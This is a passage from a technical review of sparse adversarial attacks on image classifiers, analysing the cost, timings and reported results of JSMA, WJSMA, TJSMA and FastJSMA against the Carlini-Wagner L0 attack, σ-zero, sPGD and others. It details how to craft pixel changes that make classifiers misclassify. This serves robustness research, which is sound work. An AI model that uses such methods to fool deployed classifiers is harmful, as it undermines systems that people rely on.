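The class weights in WJSMA and the distances in TJSMA reduce the number of iterations and add almost nothing to the time each one takes, so they should speed up an attack roughly in proportion to the iterations saved. The targeted timings from Combey and colleagues agree with this, but their untargeted timings show a much larger gain. On photographs of ordinary size, a single iteration can need more memory than a graphics card has, so saving iterations is not enough. FastJSMA, a later attack from Gao and colleagues, avoids this memory problem by ranking pixels differently.

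### The cost of one iteration

Each iteration has two expensive parts, computing the derivatives and scoring the pairs.

The derivatives come from backward passes through the network, from output to input. Each pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to every feature. CleverHans makes one pass per class, so an iteration takes 10 passes for digits, 43 for traffic signs and 1,000 for ImageNet.

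Most of these passes are unnecessary. The map uses only $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a sum of derivatives is the derivative of a sum:

$$\beta_i = \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_{k \neq t} Z_k$$

For any number of classes, one backward pass from the target's logit gives every $\alpha_i$, and a second from the sum of the other logits gives every $\beta_i$. This also works for WJSMA if the program treats the weights $F_k$ as constants during the second pass, and TJSMA only has to multiply the results by the distances. The maximal attacks need a pass for each class because they compute a separate $\alpha$ for each.

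The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features:

| Images | Features | Pairs | Memory for one full table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 306,936 | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 38 MB |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 11,329,264,128 | 91 GB |

An ImageNet photograph at this size is seven times as wide and as high as a CIFAR-10 image, and has about 2,400 times as many pairs of features. The last column assumes the layout in CleverHans, which stores a four-byte score for every combination of two features, storing each pair twice. CleverHans also builds tables of the same size for the summed alphas and the summed betas. Each image in a batch has its own tables, so a batch of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take 38 GB for each kind of table. The example commands in *probabilistic jsma* attack CIFAR-10 in batches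 of 100.

The number of classes doesn't affect these tables, because CleverHans adds up the non-target classes before it scores any pairs.

Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, like JSMA, do not scale to large datasets, which they attribute to the resources the saliency maps require. A program could avoid the memory problem by scoring one feature at a time against all its possible partners and keeping only the best pair so far. It would then need to store 150,528 scores at once instead of 23 billion.

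The search could also skip most of the scoring without changing the result. Among pairs that meet both sign conditions, the score never falls when $\alpha$ rises or $\beta$ falls. Suppose a feature has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, while two others have $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -2$ and $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = -1.5$. Any valid pair containing the first feature would score at least as well with one of the other two in its place, so the search can ignore the first feature. Sorting the features by $\alpha$ and scanning the list once finds every feature that at least two others beat in this way. If the alphas and betas were unrelated, about 24 of the 150,528 features would remain on average. In the worst case, where a higher $\alpha$ always comes with a higher $\beta$, all of them would remain. CleverHans does not use this shortcut, and the probability version of JSMA doesn't need it, since a plain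 sort finds its best pair.

Larger images can also need more iterations. If the distortion cap stays at 3.7% of the features, the iteration limit rises from 56 on CIFAR-10 to 2,784 on a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

### Targeted attacks on digits

Combey and colleagues timed the three targeted attacks on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with one attempt at a time on a machine with a Tesla P100 graphics card. Their success rates and L0 distances allow an independent check of the timings. A successful attempt takes half as many iterations as the number of features it changes, and a failed one takes all 56. If $s$ is the success rate, then

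$$\text{mean iterations} \approx s \cdot \frac{L_0}{2} + (1 - s) \cdot 56$$

For JSMA, the weighted average is $0.8734 \times 22.3 + 0.1266 \times 56 = 26.6$. The time per iteration in the table is calculated assuming nine attempts per image.

| | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated iterations per attempt | 26.6 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Predicted speed-up over JSMA | | 1.32 | 1.46 |
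| Measured time | 3,964 s | 3,092 s | 2,797 s |
| Measured speed-up over JSMA | | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Time per iteration | 16.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 17.0 ms |

The predictions are close, and the time per iteration is nearly the same for all three attacks. This supports the researchers' explanation that the extra multiplications are negligible and the speed-up comes from using fewer iterations. Part of the small gap may come from the CleverHans loop, which detects a success only during the next iteration, after recomputing the derivatives and scores. Adding one iteration to each success changes the predictions to 1.30 and 1.43.

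Failed attempts account for much of the speed-up. The expected speed-up factor based on the L0 distances of successful attempts alone would be only 1.17 for WJSMA and 1.26 for TJSMA.

When the researchers attacked the images in batches of 1,000, the speed advantage disappeared, and each attack took about 250 seconds. The program runs each batch until its last image is finished. At the measured failure rates, 1,000 attempts include about 127 failures for JSMA, 30 for WJSMA and 13 for TJSMA, and a single failure keeps the whole batch running for 56 iterations. Batching still made JSMA 16 times as fast and TJSMA 11 times as fast, so it saved far more time than changing the map did.

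A program could combine the two savings by removing finished images from the batch and adding new ones. Another open-source library, adversarial-attacks-pytorch, has a version of JSMA that appears to handle one image at a time, so it would benefit from a map that needs fewer iterations but not from batching.

On CIFAR-10, WJSMA and TJSMA took about 100 seconds to generate nine altered versions of one image one at a time, or 25 seconds as a batch. Each one-at-a-time attempt therefore took about 11 seconds, compared with about a third of a second on MNIST. The number of iterations is similar on both datasets, so each iteration took roughly 30 times as long on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 15 times as many pairs to search, but the network was also larger, so the timing doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the pair search.

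### Untargeted attacks on traffic signs

The same estimate fails for two of the three untargeted attacks that lower the network's output for the true class. The table gives this estimate for the test in which the attacks had full access to the traffic-sign network, again assuming that they ran on the 960 images the network classified correctly.

| Attack | Estimated iterations per image | Measured time | Time per iteration |
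| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NT-JSMA | 14.3 | 3,604 s | 263 ms |
| NT-WJSMA | 11.0 | 760 s | 72 ms |
| NT-TJSMA | 9.4 | 660 s | 73 ms |
| M-JSMA | 10.2 | 7,470 s | 761 ms |
| M-WJSMA | 8.1 | 6,302 s | 814 ms |

NT-WJSMA should be about 1.3 times as fast as NT-JSMA, and NT-TJSMA 1.5 times as fast, but the measured factors are 4.7 and 5.5. NT-JSMA failed 83 times, NT-WJSMA 45 times and NT-TJSMA 30 times, so even if successful attempts took no time, the factors would be only 1.8 and 2.8.

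NT-JSMA therefore seems to have taken nearly four times as long per iteration as the other two, although computing its saliency map takes slightly less arithmetic. At 72 milliseconds per iteration, it would have finished in about 990 seconds instead of 3,604.

Combey and colleagues present the gain as an advantage of their attacks and do not discuss NT-JSMA's time per iteration. The documentation in *probabilistic jsma* does not explain the gain either. It lists the three attacks as choices for the same command, with the same options, including batch size, which made more than a tenfold difference on MNIST. Running NT-JSMA one image at a time and the other two in batches could easily produce the gap, but there is no evidence that this happened. Until someone repeats the test, 1.3 and 1.5 are better estimates of what the new maps save.

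The estimate is more accurate for the maximal attacks. It predicts that M-WJSMA is 1.27 times as fast as M-JSMA, and the measured factor is 1.19. Both attacks are slow, and M-WJSMA took almost ten times as long as NT-TJSMA while succeeding on 24 more images. Wiyatno and Xu report no times in seconds for M-JSMA.

The maximal timings also suggest which part of an iteration takes the most time. M-WJSMA scores 86 maps per iteration and NT-WJSMA scores one, yet an iteration of M-WJSMA took only 11 times as long. If both attacks compute derivatives for all 43 classes and every map takes the same time to score, one map takes about 9 of NT-WJSMA's 72 milliseconds, or about 18 if a single table per class served for both raising and lowering. The pair search would then account for at most a quarter of the time. For images of this size, replacing the 43 backward passes with two might save more time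 than removing the pair search.

### How FastJSMA ranks pixels

Gao and colleagues designed FastJSMA as an untargeted attack for large images. It replaces the Jacobian with two gradients, combines them into one score per pixel, and changes pixels one at a time instead of in pairs.

Each gradient comes from a made-up label, a list of values that the attack treats as the correct output. Let $f_k$ be the network's output for class $k$, $N$ the number of classes, and $a$ a rival class that the attack is currently trying. The two labels are

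$$\hat{y}^-_k = \begin{cases} f_k - 1 & k = y \\ f_k + \sqrt{N} & k = a \\ f_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \hat{y}^+_k = \begin{cases} f_k - 1 & k = y \\ f_k + 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both labels set a lower target for the true class. The first also sets a much higher target for the rival $a$, while the second sets a higher target for every class except the true one. FastJSMA then uses a loss that measures how far the outputs are from the label, and differentiates it with respect to the features.

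The equations leave the loss unspecified. If it is half the squared error, and the labels stay fixed while the program differentiates, the gradients are

$$g^-_i = \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_i} - \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\partial f_a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g^+_i = \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} = \alpha_i - \beta_i$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those of NT-JSMA. FastJSMA divides each gradient by its average absolute value, multiplies the first by the number of classes, and adds the two:

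$$G_i = N\,\frac{g^-_i}{\operatorname{mean}|g^-|} + \frac{g^+_i}{\operatorname{mean}|g^+|}$$

A threshold removes pixels with small scores. The factor $N$ gives $g^-$ ten times the weight of $g^+$ on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times on ImageNet, where $g^+$ can hardly affect the ranking.

Gao and colleagues call this formula mathematically equivalent to JSMA's map, but it can rank features differently. JSMA multiplies its two quantities and applies sign conditions, while FastJSMA adds. Take two features on a ten-class network, with logits as the outputs, squared error as the loss and no rival class $a$:

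| | α | β | NT-JSMA score | $g^-$ | $g^+$ | FastJSMA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −5 | −8 |
| Feature 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | −2.5 | −14 |

A negative FastJSMA score means that raising the feature helps the attack. NT-JSMA selects feature 1, while FastJSMA selects feature 2, which lowers the true class's output faster. FastJSMA's choice differs from JSMA's, though it may well be better in some cases.

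The approximation is also unnecessary to avoid computing the Jacobian. Two backward passes are enough to compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly, so $g^-$ and $g^+$ take as much computation as the quantities they replace. FastJSMA does avoid the pair search.

The attack chooses the rival class $a$ by class probing. It lists the most probable wrong classes, runs once with each as $a$, and stops at the first run that changes the classifier's answer. If every run fails, it tries once more without a rival class. This resembles a series of targeted attacks, except that any wrong answer counts as a success. The paper's rule is to try $\sqrt{N}$ classes, and the tests used 10 on CIFAR-100 and 32 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the rule would give about three, but the tests also used a setting of 10 there, enough to cover all nine wrong classes. Raising the setting from 1 to 10 on CIFAR-10 increased the success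 rate from 35.2% to 44.7% and the time per image from 314 to 417 microseconds.

### FastJSMA, NT-JSMA and WJSMA compared

The tests ran a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Attacks could change 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 196 pixels on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size as those in CIFAR-10, in 100 classes. A control attack changed pixels at random.

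| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Time per image | L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 7.55% | 3 µs | 1.42 |
| | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 µs | 1.53 |
| | NT-JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 µs | 1.57 |
| | WJSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 µs | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 15.31% | 3 µs | 1.44 |
| | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 µs | 1.75 |
| | NT-JSMA | 43.87% | 61,166 µs | 1.55 |
| | WJSMA | 49.78% | 51,065 µs | 1.24 |
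| ImageNet | Random | 2.97% | 8 µs | 7.78 |
| | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 µs | 9.19 |

FastJSMA was about 35 times as fast as NT-JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100, with similar success rates. NT-JSMA and WJSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet, as expected from the size of the pair table.

WJSMA had the highest success rate and the lowest L2 distance on both of the datasets where it ran. This is independent evidence for the class weights, which raised the success rate by 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on CIFAR-100. Each test used 10,000 images, a more modern network and a much tighter limit than the 112 features that Combey and colleagues allowed. The paper does not state whether WJSMA ran in its targeted or untargeted form, so the weights may not be the only difference from NT-JSMA.

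WJSMA was 1.36 times as fast as NT-JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 1.20 times as fast on CIFAR-100, well below the factor of 4.7 from the traffic-sign test. A factor of 1.36 is still rather high, given the limit of four iterations per image. Fewer iterations could explain it only if WJSMA usually succeeded in its first or second iteration and NT-JSMA in its third or fourth. WJSMA's lower L2 distance does suggest that it often stopped early.

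The paper defines success as the share of tested images that the network misclassifies after the attack. Read literally, this includes images that the network already got wrong, but the random attack's results suggest that those images were not counted as successes. The networks came from Hugging Face, a website that hosts trained models. Dadalto gives a test accuracy of 79.26% for a CIFAR-100 ResNet18. If this is the network tested, it misclassified 20.7% of the CIFAR-100 images before the attack, yet the random attack's success rate was only 15.31%. Its 2.97% success rate on ImageNet also suggests this, since a ResNet18 typically misclassifies about 30% of unaltered ImageNet photographs.

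If such images still count in the total, no attack could score above about 79% on CIFAR-100. This would not change which attack has the highest success rate on a dataset, but it would make success rates hard to compare across datasets.

The unit of change is also unclear. Gao and colleagues refer to pixels, but the L2 distances fit changes to single features (one color channel of one pixel) better. Raising a feature from a random starting value to 1 moves it by a squared distance of 1/3 on average. Raising 8 features should therefore give an L2 distance of about 1.6, and raising all three channels of 8 pixels about 2.8. The random attack's measured distance was 1.42. On ImageNet, where the limit was 196, the two predictions are 8.1 and 14, and the measured distance was 7.78. The paper describes both limits as about 0.78% of the pixels, which is correct for 8 out of 1,024. But 196 out of 50,176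 is 0.39%, so the ImageNet limit was half the stated percentage.

### What each gradient contributes

Gao and colleagues also ran FastJSMA on CIFAR-10 with only one of its two gradients. The success rate was 35.75% with $g^-$ alone and 30.66% with $g^+$ alone, compared with 43.98% with both gradients. They conclude that lowering the current class has more effect than raising the others.

The experiment cannot separate those two effects, because both gradients lower the current class and raise other classes. In $g^-$, the rival class has a weight of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, while the current class has a weight of 1. Class probing also affects the comparison. The rival class appears only in $g^-$, so an attack that uses $g^+$ alone repeats the same attempt for each rival. Its success rate may be lower because it does not try several classes.

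The one-gradient versions took longer than the full attack (443 and 432 microseconds, compared with 339), although they need less computation per attempt. This is probably because the search stops early when it succeeds but goes through every attempt when it fails.

### The complexity claim

According to Gao and colleagues, the running time of JSMA grows as $M^2 N$ and that of FastJSMA as $M\sqrt{N}$, where $M$ is the number of pixels. The first formula overstates JSMA's running time. Summing over the classes first takes time proportional to $MN$, and scoring the pairs then takes time proportional to $M^2$, so the total grows as $MN + M^2$. The formula does fit M-JSMA as Wiyatno and Xu wrote it, with a loop over every pair and every class.

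The measured times do not follow either formula closely:

| Change of dataset | JSMA, formula | NT-JSMA, measured | FastJSMA, formula | FastJSMA, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 10 times | 5.2 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| CIFAR-100 to ImageNet | 24,010 times | out of memory | 155 times | 10.5 times |

The results confirm that FastJSMA is much faster and that its lead grows with the number of classes. The paper says that they confirm the theory, but they are weak evidence for the factor $\sqrt{N}$, because the probing setting was 10 on both CIFAR datasets.

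The formula for FastJSMA also leaves out the number of iterations. JSMA recomputes its gradients after each change, but FastJSMA probably does not, even though Gao and colleagues write that it changes one pixel per iteration. When they raised the limit on CIFAR-10 from 2 pixels to 50, the time per image rose only from about 318 to 411 microseconds. At the higher limit, the attack still failed on about 30% of the images, and each of those would have gone through 50 iterations in every attempt. If the attack had recomputed its gradients at each iteration, the average time should have risen several times over.

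The result is even clearer on ImageNet, where an image that resisted all 33 attempts would need $33 \times 196 \times 2$, or nearly 13,000, gradients. If only one image in ten resisted every attempt, the average would still be above 1,200 gradients per image, far too many to compute in 7.9 milliseconds on one graphics card.

The program more likely computes the two gradients once per attempt and then changes the highest-ranked pixels one after another. This would fit the paper's complexity argument, which includes only two gradient calculations. If so, part of FastJSMA's speed comes from using outdated derivatives after the first change. JSMA could save time in the same way, presumably with a lower success rate.

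NT-JSMA could recover part of the published speed-up by using two backward passes instead of one per class, and it would still choose the same pixels. The gain can be estimated roughly from the published times. NT-JSMA's success rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were almost equal and the images are the same size, so most of the difference in time should come from the number of classes. The extra 90 classes added 49,397 microseconds, or about 549 per class, which leaves about 6,300 microseconds for everything else. With two backward passes, NT-JSMA would therefore take about 7,400 microseconds on either dataset. FastJSMA would then be about 22 times as fast on CIFAR-10 instead of 35, and 10 times as fast on CIFAR-100 instead of 81. Discarding features that cannot belong to the best pair might narrow the gap further.

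### Variants with the wrong references

Gao and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists three other improvements to JSMA, but the papers it cites do not match the names. The paper cited for "JSMA++" studies whether adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. The citation for "One-pixel JSMA" is to the one-pixel attack, which searches with an evolutionary algorithm and uses no Jacobian. The citation for "Adaptive JSMA" is to HopSkipJumpAttack, which uses only the classifier's decisions and has no access to its derivatives. These citations are not evidence that any of the three variants exists.

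## Comparison with other attacks that change few pixels

WJSMA and TJSMA beat JSMA in most tests, but this doesn't show that they are strong attacks. There is much less evidence on how they compare with other sparse attacks, which aim for a low L0 distance. Combey and colleagues compared their variants with only one sparse attack from outside the JSMA family, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which changed fewer features on average but took far longer. The newer benchmarks described below have no results for JSMA or any of its variants.

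### Removing pixels instead of adding them

JSMA starts with an unchanged image and changes pixels, two at a time, until the classifier outputs the target class. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with every pixel open to change, finds an altered image that succeeds, and then removes pixels from the set it may change.

Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 distance directly, because a count of changed pixels does not respond smoothly to small changes. The L0 attack therefore repeatedly calls a second attack, which keeps the L2 distance low. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, the second attack minimises

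$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{k \neq t} Z_k(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\right)$$

The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit, and it reaches 0 when the two are equal. Unlike JSMA's $\beta$, it does not include the remaining classes. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to success relative to keeping the change small.

The L0 attack then works as follows.

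1. Run the L2 attack, allowing it to change only the pixels in the allowed set. Start with $c = 10^{-4}$ and double it after each failure.
2. If the L2 attack still fails when $c$ passes a limit such as $10^{10}$, stop and keep the last image that succeeded.
3. Otherwise, compute the gradient $g$ of $f$ at the new image and multiply each pixel's gradient by its change, giving $g_i \delta_i$.
4. Restore the pixel with the smallest product to its original value, remove it from the allowed set for good, and return to step 1.

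The product estimates how much a pixel's change helped the target. It is the same kind of Taylor estimate as TJSMA's, except that TJSMA multiplies the derivative by the change a pixel could still make. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of size 3 and has changed by 0.2, while another has a gradient of size 0.5 and has changed by 0.6. Their products are 0.6 and 0.3, so the attack removes the second pixel, although it changed more. Removing the pixel with the smallest change instead gave L0 distances 1.5 times as high. (The printed rule omits the absolute value. A helpful change makes the product negative, so the rule taken literally would remove the most useful pixel.)

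JSMA and the L0 attack are both greedy. JSMA never restores a pixel it has changed, and once the L0 attack removes a pixel from the set it may change, it never puts it back, so neither is guaranteed to find the smallest set. But the L0 attack readjusts all the remaining pixels after each removal and can use intermediate values, whereas JSMA with full steps leaves every changed pixel at its limit.

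Gradients may also be better at identifying pixels to remove than pixels to add. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the estimated and true effects of both changes. On five ImageNet models, the rank correlation was 0.43 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. The removal estimate was less reliable on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of at least 0.36 on five models and at most 0.25 on the other seven. This estimate is the same product that Carlini and Wagner use, but the measurements come from images produced by a different attack.

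In their own tests, Carlini and Wagner found that their L0 attack always succeeded and changed far fewer pixels than JSMA. For the hardest target class, it changed 33 pixels on MNIST and 24 on CIFAR-10, while the better version of JSMA needed 100 and 150. It also worked on ImageNet, where it changed 410 pixels on average for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely target.

### The L0 attack against WJSMA and TJSMA

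Combey and colleagues ran the L0 attack on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly. They report 1,000 attempts, but nine targets per image make 900, and the reported success rate corresponds to 899 successes out of 900. The results for their own variants come from the full test set.

| CIFAR-10, targeted | L0 attack | WJSMA | TJSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 100 | 8,381 | 8,381 |
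| Success rate | 99.89% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| Average L0 distance, successes only | 24.97 | 38.82 | 37.45 |
| Time for nine altered versions of an image | about 90 minutes | about 100 seconds | about 100 seconds |

TJSMA changed 50% more features than the L0 attack. Counting each failure as 112 features raises the difference to nearly 60%. The first 100 images could be easier or harder than the rest, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the choice of images alone.

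The reported averages may not use the same unit. WJSMA and TJSMA count colour features, while Carlini and Wagner normally count whole pixels, although they relaxed this rule when comparing their attack with JSMA. Combey and colleagues used the published code for the L0 attack and do not say whether its average of 24.97 counts pixels or features. If it counts pixels, the attack may have changed up to 75 features on average, possibly more than TJSMA's 37.45. Converting TJSMA's figure to pixels could only lower it, so a mismatch in units would make the L0 attack look better than it is.

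The variants were about 54 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, but this ratio depends heavily on the programs and settings. Carlini and Wagner reported that the L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, not 20 times slower as Combey and colleagues state, and they were comparing it with a JSMA program that they had made 50 times faster. They also write that no attack took more than a few minutes per attempt, whereas the L0 attack took about ten minutes in the CIFAR-10 test.

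The untargeted test on traffic signs was closer. It used the same images for every attack and capped the number of changed features at 112. The success rates again fit 960 correctly classified images, which would mean the L0 attack failed on 21 of them.

| Traffic signs, untargeted | Success rate | Average L0, successes only | Average L0, failures as 112 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 15.7 | 260,751 s |
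| M-WJSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 16.1 | 6,302 s |
| NT-TJSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 18.9 | 660 s |

The L0 attack took three days, M-WJSMA less than two hours and NT-TJSMA 11 minutes. M-WJSMA succeeded on 15 more images than the L0 attack and changed about two more features when it succeeded. If each failure is counted as changing 112 features, that difference falls to 0.4.

This correction assumes that the L0 attack failed because of the cap. The attack itself does not limit how many pixels it changes, and it never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Combey and colleagues probably counted an attempt as a failure when it changed too many features, but they do not say so. The uncertainty about units also remains.

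On this network, M-WJSMA performed nearly as well as an attack that it outpaced by a factor of 41. No such result exists for M-WJSMA on digits or ordinary photographs. In the targeted test, where the maximal approach does not apply, the L0 attack performed clearly better, unless the results being compared were in different units.

### The comparison with SparseFool

SparseFool is an untargeted attack that treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and tries to cross it by changing few pixels. Combey and colleagues compared their results with SparseFool's published ones rather than running it themselves, because they would have had to rewrite it for their software.

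SparseFool took an average of 0.34 seconds per altered image on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.69 on another. NT-TJSMA took about 0.68 seconds per successful attack on a traffic sign image. The images, networks and programs differed, and possibly the computers too, so these figures show only that both attacks take less than a second on small images, not which is faster.

Comparing success rates is no more useful. Combey and colleagues note that WJSMA and TJSMA succeeded in more than 99.5% of attempts on a LeNet-5 similar to the one in the SparseFool paper, close to SparseFool's own rate. Their attempts were targeted and capped, which makes success harder, but rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear. Combey and colleagues do not compare the number of pixels changed, which is the main measure of a sparse attack.

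### σ-zero and AttackBench

Several newer attacks search for the smallest successful change in a single run of gradient descent. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the L0 count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

The σ-zero attack estimates the number of changed features with a sum in which small changes count as fractions of a feature. At its setting of $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of features, together with a penalty for images that the classifier still gets right. After each step it cancels every change smaller than a threshold, which it raises while the classifier is wrong and lowers otherwise.

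A feature can therefore leave the set of changed features and return later, which neither JSMA nor Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack allows. Cancelling small changes is essential to keeping this set small. On one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 features, while a version with the smooth count but no cancelling changed 3,070.

The tests covered 18 models, and all the attacks in them were untargeted. The following results are for a CIFAR-10 network with no defence.

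| Attack | Success with at most 24 features | Median L0 distance | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SparseFool | 11.19% | 3,072 | 1.42 s |
| PDPGD | 41.70% | 27 | 0.64 s |
| VFGA | 77.25% | 11 | 0.17 s |
| FMN | 95.99% | 7 | 0.60 s |
| Brendel and Bethge, from an altered image | 97.50% | 7 | 4.57 s |
| σ-zero | 99.20% | 5 | 0.74 s |

PDPGD and FMN are gradient attacks that also work with other distances. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. About five percentage points of each success rate come from images the network got wrong before any change.

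SparseFool's median of 3,072 means that it typically changed every feature or failed, which is odd for a sparse attack. Its median on another CIFAR-10 model was 69. The software or its settings may have caused the high median, so the table is weak evidence against SparseFool itself.

VFGA, the attack of Césaire and colleagues, is the closest relative of the JSMA variants in this test and shares TJSMA's distance factor. It was the fastest attack in the table, but its median was about twice σ-zero's. It also needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory to process 16 ImageNet images at a time.

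VFGA cannot be used as a proxy for TJSMA because it also relies on random trials at each step. σ-zero's median of 5 is not comparable with TJSMA's average of 37.45 on CIFAR-10 because the networks differ and TJSMA was targeted at a chosen class, while any wrong class was a success for σ-zero.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks under more uniform conditions. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The benchmark's optimality score compares the change an attack needs for each image with the smallest successful change that any tested attack found. Suppose the smallest known changes for two images have sizes 4 and 8. An attack that needs changes of 6 and 10 scores 50%, and one that needs only 4 and 8 scores 100%.

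| Attack | Optimality, five CIFAR-10 models | Optimality, four ImageNet models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ-zero | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| VFGA | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| PGD-L0 | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| PDPGD | 39.3% | 53.6% |

The benchmark lists JSMA among its attacks, but its L0 results cover only FMN and the four attacks in the table. M-JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA are not on the list. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack has no L0 score in the benchmark either, and *σ-zero* does not test it, so it cannot serve as a common baseline for comparing the variants with the newer attacks.

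The limit on passes would also affect JSMA more than most attacks. The CleverHans program makes one backward pass per class in each iteration, so on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would reach the limit before finishing a second iteration. On CIFAR-10 it could complete about 180 iterations. A program that uses two backward passes per iteration, which is enough for JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA, could complete about 660 iterations on either dataset if it had enough memory to search the pairs.

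An attack's implementation can affect results as much as the choice of attack. Under a different distance measure, *AttackBench* reports that the APGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% with the version in a popular library. A fair test of the JSMA variants would need to check the implementation as well as the formula.

### Attacks with a fixed number of pixels

Other current attacks set a limit on the number of pixels they can change and try to cause an error within it. *SegPAR* (2026), which presents an attack on models that label every part of an image, lists JSMA, the L0 attack and SparseFool as early methods, then discusses Sparse-PGD (sPGD). sPGD stores where to change an image separately from how much to change it, and improves both by gradient descent. *USAD* (2026), a study of how to detect altered images, uses sPGD as its L0 attack, with limits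 of 10 to 100 pixels.

The usual standard for such budgets is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two versions of sPGD and a random search called Sparse-RS, and counts a network as fooled on an image if any of the three succeeds. Testing with only one attack can make a network look much safer than it is. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), a CIFAR-100 network trained against sPGD still classified 56.8% and 58.0% of test images correctly after the two versions of sPGD with a budget of 10, but only 41.6% after Sparse-RS with the same budget.

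In the earlier retraining experiment, Combey and colleagues measured the improvement only with JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA. The retrained networks might have been no harder to fool with a different kind of attack.

The most recent of these comparisons is in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, published in November 2026. Its attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), changes a fixed number of pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. The gradient makes promising swaps more likely, but GRS keeps a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 settings, and significantly stronger in 8. It needed less than half of sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation.

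The tests also covered σ-zero, PGD-L0 and GreedyPixel, which sets pixels one at a time in an order fixed by the gradient at the original image. JSMA is mentioned only as part of the field's history, but two of the findings concern design choices that JSMA and its variants share with weaker attacks.

JSMA always takes the pair of pixels with the highest score. On two ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted benefit to the attacker made the classifier's correct answer slightly more secure. The pixels with the steepest gradients also had the least linear effects. Like the paper's CIFAR-10 correlations, this result was not measured on JSMA's own saliency map.

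JSMA also keeps every change without testing it. When GRS did the same, the share of images that the attack failed on rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. The paper uses a simplified model to explain why the effect can be so large. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and the attack may change 20 pixels, of which 10 must be useful for it to succeed. If the gradient contains no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while random swaps that must pass a test succeed after about 300. JSMA's gradients do contain information, so skipping the test would harm it less, but testing would take only one forward pass per candidate.

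### Pixels, features and the missing test

The newer papers report conflicting results for σ-zero, partly because they count changes differently. In its creators' tests, σ-zero usually beat sPGD and Sparse-RS when all three had the same limit on changed features. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limits whole pixels instead, and reports that σ-zero and PGD-L0 failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack on standard CIFAR-10 models. Under a pixel limit, changing one colour channel counts the same as changing all three, so an attack that treats channels separately gains nothing by leaving the other two alone.

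Running time also affects how the attacks rank. *σ-zero* reports that, on one CIFAR-10 model with a limit of 24 features, the σ-zero attack had a success rate of 77.1% and Sparse-RS had 72.5%. With five times as many steps, Sparse-RS had the higher rate, 82.9% compared with 80.9% for σ-zero.

The tests count changes as follows:

| Test | Unit of L0 distance | Results for JSMA or its variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
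| Carlini and Wagner | Pixels, relaxed to features for comparisons with JSMA | JSMA with logits and with probabilities |
| Combey and colleagues | Features for their own attacks, not stated for the L0 attack | JSMA, NT-JSMA, M-JSMA and the weighted and Taylor versions |
| *σ-zero* | Features | None |
| *AttackBench* | Features | None, although JSMA is on the list of attacks |
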